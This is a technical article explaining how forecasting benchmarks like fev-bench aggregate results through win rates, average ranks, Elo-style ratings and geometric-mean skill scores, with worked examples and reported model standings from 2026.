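$$W_j = \frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{k \neq j} W_{jk}.$$

In the four-task example, A's average win rate is (75 + 75 + 75)/3 = 75%, and B's is (100 + 100 + 25)/3 = 75%. S has 37.5% and N has 12.5%. A beats B on three of the four tasks, but their average win rates are equal because B beats S and N on every task.

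The average win rate of method $j$ is the probability that it has a lower error than a randomly chosen other method on a randomly chosen task, with a tie counted as half.

Each pairwise comparison produces one win, split if the methods tie, so the average win rates across all methods always have a mean of 50%, whether the methods are strong or weak. Skill scores have no fixed mean, and every method except the reference can have a positive one. In fev-bench, the pretrained model Sundial has a skill score of 33.4% but an average win rate of 48.0%, slightly below the mean.

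### The link to average rank

Many benchmarks report an average rank instead. On each task, the method with the lowest error has rank 1, the next has rank 2, and so on, and tied methods share the average of the positions that they occupy. The rank of a method is therefore

$$\text{rank} = 1 + (\text{number of methods with a lower error}) + \tfrac{1}{2}(\text{number of tied methods}).$$

A method has $M-1$ competitors on each task. It loses to those with a lower error, gets half a win against those that tie, and beats the rest. Its number of wins is therefore $M-1$ minus the number of methods with a lower error, minus half the number of tied methods, which equals $(M-1) - (\text{rank}-1)$. Dividing by $M-1$ and averaging over all tasks gives

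$$W_j = 1 - \frac{\overline{\text{rank}}_j - 1}{M-1},$$

where $\overline{\text{rank}}_j$ is the average rank over tasks. The table checks this for the four-task example.

| | S | N | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly load | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Daily sales | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Monthly tourism | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Yearly output | 2.5 | 2.5 | 4 | 1 |
| Average rank | 2.875 | 3.625 | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| Average win rate | 37.5% | 12.5% | 75% | 75% |

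The average rank can also be computed from the average win rate, as $1 + (1 - W_j)(M-1)$. Chronos-2 has an average win rate of 91.4% among the 21 methods in fev-bench (measured by SQL), so its average rank is 1 + 0.086 × 20 = 2.7. The seasonal-naive forecast has an average win rate of 19.6% and an average rank of 17.1.

Average rank and average win rate always put the methods in the same order, but an average rank is hard to interpret without knowing how many methods were compared. The M-competition had 21 methods that ran on all 1,001 series and 24 that ran on a sample of 111. An average rank of 12 would be slightly worse than the middle among 21 methods, a win rate of 45%, but slightly better than the middle among 24, a win rate of 52%. Dividing by $M-1$ adjusts the win rate for the number of methods, but the win rate still depends on which methods are compared.

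### Bradley-Terry and Elo ratings

Chess players know a different summary of wins and losses, the Elo rating. Leaderboards for language models and for methods that predict from tables of data use similar ratings, which they compute with a model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. The Bradley-Terry model gives each method $j$ a rating $\theta_j$ and assumes that

$$P(j \text{ beats } k) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(\theta_j - \theta_k)/400}}.$$

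Equal ratings mean even chances, and a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, or a 91% chance of winning. Only differences in ratings matter, so the analyst must fix one rating, for example by giving the seasonal-naive forecast 1,000 points. *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) applies this approach to algorithms tested on many datasets, and notes that the standard model does not allow for ties. evaluma counts a tie as half a win and half a loss.

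The fitted ratings are those that make the observed wins and losses most probable. If S, A and B are the only forecasters and S's rating is set to 1,000, A is rated 1,377 and B 1,305.

| Comparison | Observed win rate | Win rate implied by the ratings |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 75% | 60% |
| A against S | 75% | 90% |
| B against S | 100% | 85% |

The win rates predicted from the ratings are all off by 15 percentage points, because one number per method cannot describe how A does equally well against a strong opponent and a weak one. But each method's predicted win rates add up to the same total as its actual ones. A's two win rates add up to 150% in both columns, and B's (against A and S) add up to 25 + 100 = 125% in the actual results and 40 + 85 = 125% in the predictions. Whenever finite best-fitting ratings exist, each method's predicted total number of wins equals its actual total.

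That property explains why the ratings rank the methods in the same order as the average win rate, which Shchur and colleagues prove for benchmarks that run every method on every task. The sum of the chances that a method with rating $x$ would beat each of the $M$ methods in the field rises with $x$. At method $j$'s rating $\theta_j$, this sum equals $j$'s total win rate against its $M-1$ competitors plus one half, because the field includes $j$ itself and the model gives methods with equal ratings even chances. A method with a higher rating therefore has a higher average win rate. When N is also in the field, A and B have the same average win rate and the same rating, so the model gives them even chances against each other, although A won three of their four comparisons.

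The argument fails if some pairs are compared more often than others, because the sum then has different weights for different methods. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) restates the theorem for votes between language models and notes that it may not hold when the match-ups are uneven. The same problem arises in forecasting benchmarks when results are missing.

The ratings can also be infinite. *Neural Bradley-Terry Rating* (2023) gives the example of a player who has won at least once and never lost. If the field were only S, N and B, then B would win every comparison, and raising its rating would always improve the fit. The average win rate does not have this problem, since B's would be 100%. Ford stated the general condition for finite ratings in 1957: however the methods are split into two groups, some method in each group must beat some method in the other at least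 once. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* describes how to use graph theory to check for cases that fail this condition, and how to analyse the results anyway.

### How the field changes the average win rate

A method's average win rate depends on its competitors, so it can change even when the method's forecasts stay the same. Suppose a benchmark starts with S, A and B. Its organisers then add N, and later the drift forecast D, which extends a series in a straight line at its average past rate of change. D has MASE values of 4.2, 1.3, 2.1 and 2.2 on the four tasks.

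| Field | S | N | D | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S, A, B | 12.5% | – | – | **75%** | 62.5% |
| S, A, B, N | 37.5% | 12.5% | – | **75%** | **75%** |
| S, A, B, N, D | 53.1% | 34.4% | 6.25% | 75% | **81.25%** |

A has the highest average win rate in the smallest field, ties with B once N is added, and falls behind B once D is added. Their errors and their skill scores (18.1% for A and 31.8% for B) stay the same throughout. A beats every opponent on three of the four tasks, so its average stays at 75%. B beats each weak method on all four tasks, so its average rises with each one added, as its poor result against A counts for less. In the full field, A comes second even though it beats each of the other four methods on most tasks. The Elo ratings always give the same order as the average win rate here, so their order changes in the same way.

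The size of the effect follows from the definition. If a method has an average win rate of $W$ in a field of $M$ methods, and a new competitor arrives against which its win rate is $w$, the new average is

$$W + \frac{w - W}{M}.$$

Adding a new method to the comparison raises an existing method's average win rate if the existing method beats the new one more often than it beats its other opponents on average, and lowers it if less often. The effect can be large in a field of three, but in a field of 21 one new method changes another's average by less than 5 percentage points.

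Adding one model to a benchmark can reverse the order of two others whose average win rates are close. In fev-bench, the pretrained models Moirai-2.0 and Chronos-Bolt have average win rates of 67.4% and 67.0%. Adding a model would reverse their order if Chronos-Bolt beat it on about eight more of the 100 tasks than Moirai-2.0 did.

Shchur and colleagues recomputed their results without Moirai-2.0. The average win rate rose from 19.6% to 20.4% for the seasonal-naive forecast and from 51.4% to 52.4% for TFT, a neural network that they train separately for each task, because both had done worse against Moirai-2.0 than against their average opponent. All the skill scores stayed the same.

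Adding models has had a much larger effect. *t0* reports win rates on the same 100 tasks, also measured by SQL, after many new models were added to fev-bench.

| Method | Win rate among 21 methods | Win rate in the larger field | Skill score in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 91.4% | 81.2% | 47.3% |
| TiRex | 83.3% | 69.8% | 42.6% |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 79.6% | 65.9% | 42.2% |
| Chronos-Bolt | 67.0% | 51.0% | 38.9% |
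| Seasonal naive | 19.6% | 12.9% | 0% |

The seasonal-naive forecast's win rate fell by a third, although its forecasts did not change. Chronos-2 lost 10 percentage points, and Chronos-Bolt went from well above the middle of the field to almost exactly the middle. A reader who compared 81.2% in one paper with 83.3% in another would wrongly conclude that Chronos-2 is less accurate than TiRex. The order of the methods was more stable than their win rates. The ten methods that appear in both the table of *t0* and the original field of 21 are in the same order in both.

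*t0* does not give the size of the larger field, but it can be estimated from the paper's table, which contains 12 models that are not among the original 21. If the field consists of those 33 methods, Chronos-2's average rank went from 2.7 to 7.0. The seasonal-naive forecast's pairwise win rates added up to 20 × 19.6% = 392% against its original opponents and 32 × 12.9% = 413% against all of them. The difference is about 21%, so the seasonal-naive forecast would have beaten each newcomer on a little under 2% of tasks on average.

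Some of the 12 newcomers are versions of the same model. They include five sizes of the pretrained model Toto 2.0 and both models introduced in *t0*, t0-alpha and the larger t0-beta. t0-beta beats t0-alpha on 83 of the 100 tasks. This is above its average win rate of 78.8%, so including t0-alpha raises t0-beta's average, though only by about 0.1 percentage points in a field of 33. The gain would be larger in a small field, or if a developer entered many weaker versions.

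The choice of competitors can also affect statistical tests. *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?* (2015) shows that a common test based on average ranks can find a significant difference between two algorithms with one set of competitors but not with another. It recommends tests that use only the two algorithms' own results.

### Win rates against one fixed opponent

Percent Better reports each method's win rate against a single fixed method, so the result doesn't depend on which other methods are compared. Against S, A has a win rate of 75% and B has 100%. This measure ranks B above A, even though A beats B on three tasks out of four.

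The drawback is that good methods all have win rates close to 100% if the fixed opponent is weak. A hypothetical method with an error 1% below S's on every task would have a 100% win rate against S, as B does, but a skill score of only 1%, compared with B's 31.8%. By the estimate above, the 12 newcomers in fev-bench beat the seasonal-naive forecast on about 98% of tasks on average, which leaves almost no room to tell them apart. Their skill scores range from 40.7% to 48.7%.

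A stronger fixed opponent would spread the methods' win rates out more. Against Chronos-Bolt, for example, older models would lose most tasks and the newest would win most. But the organisers would have to choose the opponent, and their choice would favour methods that happen to do well on the tasks where that opponent is weak. An average over many opponents depends less on any one of them, though it changes whenever methods are added or removed.

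### Cycles

Pairwise win rates may not produce a consistent ranking. Suppose three methods, X, Y and Z, have the following errors on three tasks.

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Task 2 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Task 3 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.7 |

X beats Y on tasks 1 and 3, Y beats Z on tasks 1 and 2, and Z beats X on tasks 2 and 3. Each method loses to one of the others on two of the three tasks, so the pairwise win rates don't identify a best method. All three have an average win rate of 50%.

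A weaker copy of one method can break the tie. Suppose Y's developer adds a version with errors of 0.81, 0.71 and 0.91, slightly worse than Y on every task. Y beats the copy on all three tasks, X beats it on two and Z on one. The average win rates are now 67% for Y, 56% for X and 44% for Z. Y leads because its developer entered a second, worse model.

Skill scores cannot form a cycle, because they rank each method by a single number, its geometric mean. The average error ratios between methods also multiply across comparisons. If X's errors are on average 10% lower than Y's, and Y's are 10% lower than Z's, then X's are 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 times Z's, or 19% lower, provided clipping changes none of the ratios.

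Elections raise the same problem, with voters in place of tasks and candidates in place of methods, and the average win rate corresponds to a voting rule called the Borda count. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no rule for combining rankings of three or more candidates can always satisfy three conditions together. For forecasting, the conditions are that a method that is better on every task must rank higher overall, that the order of two methods must depend only on how the tasks order those two, and that no single task may decide the whole ranking. Average win rates violate the second condition, as adding N and D shows. The aggregate skill score violates it in a different way, because it uses the sizes of the errors as well as their order. If A's MASE on yearly output fell from 3.00 to 1.01, A would still lose that task to B but would overtake B on skill score, by 37.6% to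 31.8%. Adding other methods, however, cannot change the order of two methods' skill scores.

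## What the two measures say about current forecasting models

On fev-bench, the skill score and the average win rate rank 21 forecasting methods in nearly the same order. Shchur and colleagues ran the methods on all 100 tasks and computed both measures twice, with SQL for quantile forecasts and with MASE for point forecasts, which give a single value per date. The table lists nine of the methods, ordered by win rate on SQL.

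| Method | Win rate, SQL | Skill, SQL | Win rate, MASE | Skill, MASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 91.4% | 47.3% | 87.2% | 35.5% |
| TiRex | 83.3% | 42.6% | 77.0% | 30.0% |
| FlowState | 73.3% | 39.9% | 70.5% | 27.8% |
| TabPFN-TS | 69.7% | 41.5% | 63.9% | 29.8% |
| TFT | 51.4% | 32.2% | 45.7% | 20.5% |
| Statistical ensemble | 45.5% | 20.7% | 47.7% | 16.4% |
| CatBoost | 34.4% | 23.0% | 52.4% | 23.7% |
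| AutoETS | 33.0% | −26.8% | 33.1% | 2.3% |
| Seasonal naive | 19.6% | 0% | 20.0% | 0% |

Chronos-2, TiRex and FlowState are pretrained on large collections of series and forecast new ones without further training. TabPFN-TS also forecasts new series without further training, using a model built for tables. The statistical ensemble combines several classical models, and CatBoost builds decision trees. AutoETS automatically selects an exponential smoothing model, which gives recent observations more weight than older ones.

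With SQL, the rankings by skill score and by win rate have a rank correlation of 0.97, and ten of the 21 methods, including the top three, have the same position in both. FlowState, Toto-1.0 and TabPFN-TS come next by win rate, and in the reverse order by skill score. Shchur and colleagues write that all the pretrained models are substantially more accurate than the best statistical and task-specific ones. The pretrained model Sundial is an exception, because it leads the task-specific model TFT by only 1.2 points on skill score and trails it on win rate, 48.0% to 51.4%.

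### The standings in late 2026

Google released TimesFM-3 on 31 August 2026. *TimesFM-3* (Jain and Sen, 2026) reports that the model has the best average rank of the pretrained models on fev-bench, for both point and quantile forecasts. The table below combines skill scores from *TimeRSI* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2026), an October paper that copied them from the public leaderboard, with win rates from *t0*, dated 22 September.

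| Model | Developer | Skill, SQL | Skill, MASE | Win rate, SQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-3 | Google | 49.0% | 37.8% | 86.8% |
| ChakraTS | – | 48.1% | 36.9% | – |
| Chronos-2 | Amazon | 47.3% | 35.5% | 81.2% |
| Lingjiang2.0 | – | 47.0% | 35.4% | – |
| t0-beta | The Forecasting Company | 46.7% | 34.9% | 78.8% |
| TiRex-2 | NXAI | 45.5% | 33.7% | 77.7% |
| Toto 2.0 (largest version) | Datadog | 44.4% | 32.5% | 77.5% |
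| TabPFN-TS-3 | Prior Labs | 43.1% | 30.6% | 61.7% |
| TiRex | NXAI | 42.6% | 30.0% | 69.8% |

The leading models have similar accuracy. TimesFM-3's quantile errors are about 3% lower than Chronos-2's and 8% lower than Toto 2.0's. TimesFM-3's skill score was 48.7% in *t0* and 49.0% a few weeks later. Adding competitors does not change a model's skill score, so the TimesFM-3 entry must have changed.

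The number of methods compared has grown from 21 in the fev-bench paper to 29 in mid-September, when Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) placed a general model for tables, with no training on time series, sixth by skill. The snapshot in *TimeRSI* has 31 entries, even though it leaves out three of the five sizes of Toto 2.0 that *t0* includes. In November, *TAFSUT* (Si Salem, Doroch and colleagues, 2026) ranked its own model eighth among the open-weight pretrained models on both point and quantile forecasts. It also reports higher skill for that model than for Chronos-2, which would put Chronos-2 ninth or lower in that group. The two tables above give different win rates for Chronos-2, and the paper *Chronos-2* reports a third, 92.4%, with the same skill score of 47.3%.

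TimeRSI, a system that adapts to each task, has the highest score. Its coding agent writes programs that prepare the inputs of TimesFM-3 and correct its outputs, tests them on past data and revises them. Liu and colleagues report a skill of 51.2% on SQL and 40.6% on MASE. They had submitted the result to the leaderboard, but it was not yet listed. TimeRSI's errors on SQL are 4% lower than those of TimesFM-3 alone. The comparison with pretrained models is uneven because the agent could read each task's description and practise on its past data.

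### Point forecasts and quantile forecasts

Chronos-2's skill is about 12 points higher on SQL than on MASE. A method's relative SQL equals its relative MASE times a quantile factor. This factor is the method's SQL-to-MASE ratio divided by that of the seasonal-naive forecast. The equation also holds for geometric means across tasks, as long as clipping changes no values. For Chronos-2, 0.645 × 0.817 = 0.527, so its quantiles reduce the relative error by a further 18%.

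| Method | Relative MASE | Quantile factor | Relative SQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-3 | 0.622 | 0.82 | 0.510 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.645 | 0.82 | 0.527 |
| AutoARIMA | 0.884 | 0.89 | 0.787 |
| Statistical ensemble | 0.836 | 0.95 | 0.793 |
| CatBoost | 0.763 | 1.01 | 0.770 |
| Naive | 1.167 | 1.25 | 1.454 |
| AutoETS | 0.977 | 1.30 | 1.268 |

A quantile factor of 0.82 can mean that Chronos-2 describes uncertainty well or that the seasonal-naive forecast describes it badly. The seasonal-naive forecast has no quantiles of its own, so they have to be constructed, and crude ones inflate every competitor's skill.

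Suppose that outcomes are normally distributed around the seasonal-naive forecast. A competitor gives exactly the same point forecasts, with the correct spread. Its skill on MASE is 0%. Its skill on SQL depends on the spread given to the seasonal-naive forecast:

| Spread of the seasonal-naive quantiles | Competitor's skill on SQL |
|---|---|
| Correct | 0% |
| None (the same number at all nine levels) | 23% |
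| Twice too wide | 13% |
| Three times too wide | 31% |

A poor reference could by itself produce a gain as large as the 18% that Chronos-2 gets from its quantiles. But a good model can also widen its quantiles on dates that are harder to predict, while a fixed spread is too wide on calm days and too narrow on turbulent ones. The aggregate scores cannot separate these two causes. MASE skill is the safer measure of how much a model improves on the baseline in predicting the level of a series, and differences between models' SQL skill are safer to rely on than any one model's distance from zero.

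### AutoETS against the seasonal-naive forecast

On SQL, AutoETS has a higher win rate than the seasonal-naive forecast, 33.0% against 19.6%, but its skill is −26.8%. The loss comes from its quantiles, since its point forecasts have a skill of 2.3% on MASE. Its relative error is 1.30 times as large on SQL as on MASE.

That factor is an average over 100 tasks. AutoETS has almost the same win rate on SQL as on MASE (33.0% and 33.1%). If its quantiles were 1.3 times worse on every task, it would lose many close comparisons and its win rate would fall. This suggests that the worse quantiles are concentrated on a few tasks, many of which AutoETS was already losing. Quantiles 13.5 times worse on just ten tasks, or 3.7 times worse on just 20, would produce the same average.

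Results on the smaller version of fev-bench, which has 20 of the 100 tasks, also suggest that AutoETS does very badly on a few tasks. Its win rate there is 32.2%, nearly the same as on all 100 tasks, but its skill score is −9.4%. Its skill score on the other 80 tasks must therefore be about −32%.

Long horizons are the likeliest source. In an exponential smoothing model with a trend, each surprise moves the level of the series by a fraction $\alpha$ and its slope by a fraction $\beta$. The variance of the forecast $h$ steps ahead is

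$$\sigma^2\left(1 + \sum_{j=1}^{h-1} (\alpha + \beta j)^2\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the typical one-step error. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and no trend, the spread at 288 steps is 8.5 times the one-step spread. With $\beta = 0.1$, it is 289 times. The point forecast can still be reasonable while the outer quantiles are absurdly far apart. The naive and drift forecasts, whose uncertainty also grows with the horizon, have similarly bad quantile factors of 1.25 and 1.23.

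fev-bench has seven tasks with five-minute data and a horizon of one day, which is 288 steps. Shchur and colleagues also limited the statistical models to the last 1,000 observations and to seasonal periods of at most 200, so on these tasks AutoETS cannot use the daily cycle. The seasonal-naive forecast simply repeats it.

### The statistical ensemble against CatBoost

On SQL, the statistical ensemble has a higher win rate than CatBoost (45.5% against 34.4%) but a lower skill score (20.7% against 23.0%). On MASE, CatBoost leads on both measures. The ensemble's higher win rate on SQL therefore comes from its quantiles.

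CatBoost's skill score hardly changes between MASE and SQL, but its win rate falls by 18 points. Its quantile forecasts are about as good as the seasonal-naive baseline's, while most of its close competitors have better ones and overtake it on SQL. A model's win rate can therefore fall this far even if the model does no worse relative to the baseline.

The two methods have similar skill scores, with the ensemble's errors only 3% higher on average. The ensemble does better than CatBoost against the field as a whole, so it must do much worse on some tasks to trail it on skill. These may again be the five-minute tasks, because the ensemble has the same limit on its seasonal period. When Shchur and colleagues gave every frequency equal weight, the ensemble overtook CatBoost on skill, 23.2% to 20.5%, as one would expect if its worst results are on high-frequency data.

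### Large gains on a few tasks

TabPFN-TS-3 shows the opposite pattern. Its skill on SQL in *t0* is slightly higher than TiRex's, 43.1% to 42.6%, but its win rate is 8 points lower. TabPFN-TS-3 can use covariates (related information such as planned promotions or weather forecasts), and TiRex cannot. On the 42 tasks with covariates that change over time, TabPFN-TS-3 has the higher skill, 43.3% to 38.7%. These figures imply that TiRex leads by about 45% to 43% on the other 58 tasks. TabPFN-TS-3 makes up for many small losses with larger gains on tasks where covariates help.

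An experiment in *t0* shows how uneven such gains are. The paper's smaller model, t0-alpha, forecast 30 tasks with and without covariates whose future values are known. The covariates raised its skill score from 36.7% to 43.0% but helped on only 19 tasks. They cut the error by 51% on German electricity prices and by 43% on daily sales at the Rossmann drugstore chain. On the logarithmic scale of the skill score, the gains on these two tasks equal about 40% of the net gain across all 30.

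### Reading the two measures together

If one method has the higher win rate and another the higher skill, the first usually has many small wins and a few large losses. If method A has a head-to-head win rate of $w$ against method B but lower skill, A's average losing margin, measured in logarithms, must be more than $w/(1-w)$ times its average winning margin. In the four-task example, $w$ is 75%, so the average losing margin must be more than three times the average winning margin. It is about nine times as large, 1.10 against 0.12.

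The rule applies to comparisons between methods, because a single method can have a high win rate and low skill without failing on any task. For any particular pair of methods, the head-to-head win rate is a better guide than the average win rate.

A user who wants to run one model on every task should look at the skill score first, because the model's failures on any task will affect them. AutoETS looks better than the seasonal-naive forecast by win rate, but its quantile errors are 27% higher on average. The skill score can still understate large failures, because the geometric mean reduces their weight. *A Verifier from the Past* (2026) tested methods that use extra computation at forecast time to improve pretrained models. It found that some of them raised skill on fev-bench but worsened the plain average of the CRPS. Those methods also produced no results for eight short-horizon tasks,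 which may explain part of the difference. A user whose losses are proportional to the size of the errors should check the plain average too.

Neither measure includes running time. TabPFN-TS takes a median of 109 seconds per 100 series, while TiRex takes 0.2 seconds and has a slightly higher skill score. Hyndman (2026), in *Evaluating time series foundation model claims*, warns that a model with a small lead on a leaderboard may be the wrong choice if it takes ten times as long to run.

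A user who can pick a model for each task should give more weight to win rates, because they can avoid a model on the few tasks where it fails. In the four-task example, A has a skill of only 18.1%, but using A on three tasks and B on yearly output gives 37.8%, compared with 31.8% for B alone. The average win rate is still only a rough filter, because moving from sixth place to fifth raises it as much as moving from second to first, and it undervalues specialists such as TabPFN-TS-3. Win rates on tasks like the user's own are more useful.

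The user also has to identify the right model before seeing the outcome. Liu and colleagues tested a version of their system that proposed as many candidate programs for each task as the full system but did not revise them in response to errors. Its skill on SQL was 42.8%, against 49.0% for unadapted TimesFM-3, so choosing among candidates made the forecasts worse. Hyndman notes that an average over many datasets can hide wide variation on the kind of series a business needs to forecast. He advises organisations to test the models on their own data with rolling evaluation rather than rely on a leaderboard.

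## How the choice of reference forecast affects scores and rankings

So far, every skill score has used the seasonal-naive forecast as its reference. A benchmark could instead use the last observed value, a statistical model or a neural network. If the benchmark combines relative errors with a geometric mean, changing the reference changes every score but normally not the ranking. With an arithmetic mean, it can also change which method ranks first.

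### Arithmetic means favour the reference

Suppose method P has errors of 1 and 2 on two tasks, and method Q has errors of 2 and 1, so neither is better overall. With P as the reference, Q's relative errors are 2 and 0.5, which average 1.25, so Q looks 25% worse. With Q as the reference, P's relative errors are 0.5 and 2, so P looks 25% worse. The geometric mean of the relative errors is 1 with either reference.

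The asymmetry arises because doubling an error adds 1 to the ratio, while halving it subtracts only 0.5. For any set of relative errors $r_1, \dots, r_R$,

$$\left(\frac{1}{R}\sum_{i=1}^{R} r_i\right)\left(\frac{1}{R}\sum_{i=1}^{R} \frac{1}{r_i}\right) \geq 1,$$

and the two sides are equal only if all the ratios are equal. Two methods can therefore each look worse than the other, but they cannot each look better. An arithmetic mean below 1 is still informative, because the geometric mean is never larger than the arithmetic mean, so the method must also have a positive skill score. An arithmetic mean above 1 leaves open which of the two is better.

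The bias grows with the spread of the relative errors. In the four-task example, B's relative errors against S range from 0.5 to 0.9, and their arithmetic mean of 0.700 is close to their geometric mean of 0.682. A's range from 0.5 to 1.5, with an arithmetic mean of 0.888 and a geometric mean of 0.819.

Fleming and Wallace warn in *How not to lie with statistics* (1986) that arithmetic means of normalised results lead to mistaken conclusions. Their argument for the geometric mean, which Smith attacked, starts from this problem.

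### The same bias in MASE

Davydenko and Fildes (2013), in *Measuring forecasting accuracy*, show that MASE has this bias too. Over many series, MASE is a weighted arithmetic mean of ratios:

$$\text{MASE} = \frac{\sum_i n_i r_i}{\sum_i n_i}, \qquad r_i = \frac{\text{MAE}_i}{\text{MAE}_i^{\,b}}.$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of forecasts for series $i$, $\text{MAE}_i$ is the method's mean absolute error, and $\text{MAE}_i^{\,b}$ is the naive forecast's mean absolute error in the series' past. If a method cuts the naive error from 10 to 8 on one series, the ratio falls from 1 to 0.8. If it raises the error from 8 to 10 on another, the ratio rises from 1 to 1.25. A MASE above 1 therefore does not necessarily mean that the naive forecast was more accurate on average. Short series are also more likely to have very small denominators, which produce very large ratios.

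Davydenko and Fildes propose the average relative MAE, which is the weighted geometric mean of the ratios:

$$\text{AvgRelMAE} = \left(\prod_i r_i^{\,n_i}\right)^{1/\sum_i n_i}.$$

The denominator of $r_i$ is now the error of the forecast that someone hopes to improve on, measured on the same dates. A test of the measure used 412 products from a European maker of household and personal care goods. The company's software forecast each product one month ahead, and its experts then changed 4,779 of the 6,882 forecasts. The table shows how much the experts' changes raised or lowered the error according to three measures.

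| Measure | Experts raised the forecast | Experts lowered the forecast | All changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute percentage error | +58% | −36% | +19% |
| MASE | 0% | −26% | −6% |
| Average relative MAE | −4% | −29% | −10% |

A manager who relied on percentage errors would tell the experts to stop adjusting the forecasts, but one who relied on the average relative MAE would tell them to continue. The experts' adjustments made 57% of the forecasts more accurate, which supports continuing.

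MASE divides by the naive forecast's past error, while the average relative MAE divides by the software's error on the same dates as the forecast being scored. Outliers from short series also affect MASE. The gap between the two measures therefore reflects more than the arithmetic mean's bias.

When each ratio comes from a single forecast, the geometric mean can favour a method that makes mostly small errors and a few very large ones. Davydenko and Fildes simulated such a method alongside another with the same error variance. The geometric mean of the single-forecast ratios was 0.69 in favour of the first method, although the two were equally good by root mean square error. Averaging the errors within each series before dividing reduces the distortion, and they found the distortion negligible with more than four forecasts per series.

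### Why the reference cancels in a geometric mean

Let $g_j$ be the geometric mean of method $j$'s own errors over the $R$ tasks, and $g_{\text{ref}}$ that of the reference. If clipping changes nothing, the geometric mean of the relative errors is

$$1 - \text{skill}_j = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{R} \frac{E_{ij}}{E_i^{\text{ref}}}\right)^{1/R} = \frac{g_j}{g_{\text{ref}}}.$$

Every method's $g_j$ is divided by the same positive number, so the order of the methods depends only on their own errors. The ratio between two methods does not depend on the reference either:

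$$\frac{1 - \text{skill}_j}{1 - \text{skill}_k} = \frac{g_j}{g_k}.$$

The proof needs only one positive number per task, which does not even have to be the error of a forecast.

It also gives a formula for converting scores from an old reference to a new one. If the new reference has a skill of $s$ against the old one, then

$$\text{skill}_j^{\text{new}} = 1 - \frac{1 - \text{skill}_j^{\text{old}}}{1 - s}.$$

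In the four-task example, the naive forecast N has a skill score of −69.9% against S, so $1 - s = 1.699$. The table shows the scores against S, N and B.

| Reference | S | N | A | B | Gap between B and A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S (seasonal naive) | 0% | −69.9% | 18.1% | 31.8% | 13.7 points |
| N (naive) | 41.1% | 0% | 51.8% | 59.9% | 8.1 points |
| B | −46.7% | −149.2% | −20.1% | 0% | 20.1 points |

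The order is the same in every row, and A's errors are always 1.20 times B's. The gap in points changes because it equals $(g_A - g_B)/g_{\text{ref}}$. A weak reference has a large $g_{\text{ref}}$, which raises the good methods' scores and pushes them closer together.

The same conversion works for published results. This table rescales the SQL skill scores of Shchur and colleagues to two other references. The figures are approximate because of rounding and possible clipping.

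| Method | Against naive | Against seasonal naive (published) | Against AutoARIMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 63.8% | 47.3% | 33.0% |
| TiRex | 60.5% | 42.6% | 27.1% |
| Chronos-Bolt | 58.0% | 38.9% | 22.4% |
| Statistical ensemble | 45.5% | 20.7% | −0.8% |
| Seasonal naive | 31.2% | 0% | −27.1% |

Chronos-2 leads TiRex by 3.3, 4.7 or 5.9 points, depending on the reference, but its errors are 8% lower in every column.

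Invariance to the reference is a good reason to reject the arithmetic mean of ratios, but it does not favor either the geometric mean or Smith's total errors over the other, because the reference also cancels in a ratio of totals. A's total MASE is 1.50 times B's, whichever method's total we divide both by. The geometric mean has the further advantage that rescaling all the errors on one task, for example by switching from megawatts to kilowatts, does not change the ranking.

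### Where the ranking can still change

The proof fails if clipping changes some of the ratios. Suppose methods F and G have these errors on two tasks:

| | F | G | Weak reference | Strong reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 50 | 1 |
| Task 2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |
| Skill of F | | | 92.9% | 55.3% |
| Skill of G | | | 92.3% | 75.5% |

Against the weak reference, both methods have a relative error below 0.01 on task 1. Clipping raises both errors to 0.01, which removes G's fourfold advantage on that task, and F wins because it has the lower error on task 2. Against the strong reference, no errors are clipped and G wins easily.

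This seems to have happened in *WhatIf-Bench* (Ashok, Parmar and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether models can forecast how a system responds to a planned change, such as new settings in a water network. Its 37,665 tasks come from 100 simulated series. The main reference repeats the last observed value, but the paper also reports skill against a linear regression that uses the planned changes as inputs. Switching the reference to linear regression lowers skill on a quantile error measure from 72.5% to 63.1% for the language model Claude Opus 4.8 and from 61.6% to 46.9% for TimesFM-3.

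Changing the reference forecast does not change the order of the models on the quantile measure, but it swaps one pair on the percentage error for point forecasts, although Ashok and colleagues write that the order does not change. The forecasting model t0-gamma leads Gemini 3.1 Pro with medium reasoning effort by 58.4% to 58.2% against the last value, and trails it by 42.5% to 43.4% against linear regression. This swap could not happen without clipping. Failed runs are too rare to explain it, since no language model failed on more than 16 tasks.

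The scores of ridge regression, a close relative of linear regression, also suggest clipping. On the quantile measure, linear regression has a skill of 26.2% against the last value, and ridge regression has 25.4%. From these scores, the conversion formula gives ridge regression a skill of −1.1% against linear regression, but the paper reports −5.6%. The simulated effects contain no noise, so linear regression may be almost exact on a few tasks. Clipping would hide much of linear regression's lead over ridge regression on those tasks when the last value is the reference, but not when linear regression is.

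Changing the reference can also change rankings if a benchmark gives failed runs the reference's score, as fev-bench does, because the penalty for failing then depends on the reference.

The scale in MASE and SQL is a less obvious exception. Replacing the method in the denominator of the skill score does not change the ranking, but replacing the scale $a$ can, because a task's error is an arithmetic mean over series. The scale is the average past error of the seasonal-naive forecast, which depends on the period $m$. If a daily task has two series, a shop with a strong weekly pattern and a warehouse with none, changing $m$ can change how much each series counts in the mean.

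| | Shop | Warehouse | MASE with $m=7$ | MASE with $m=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale with $m=7$ | 10 | 20 | | |
| Scale with $m=1$ | 40 | 10 | | |
| Error of F | 8 | 12 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Error of G | 12 | 8 | 0.80 | 0.55 |

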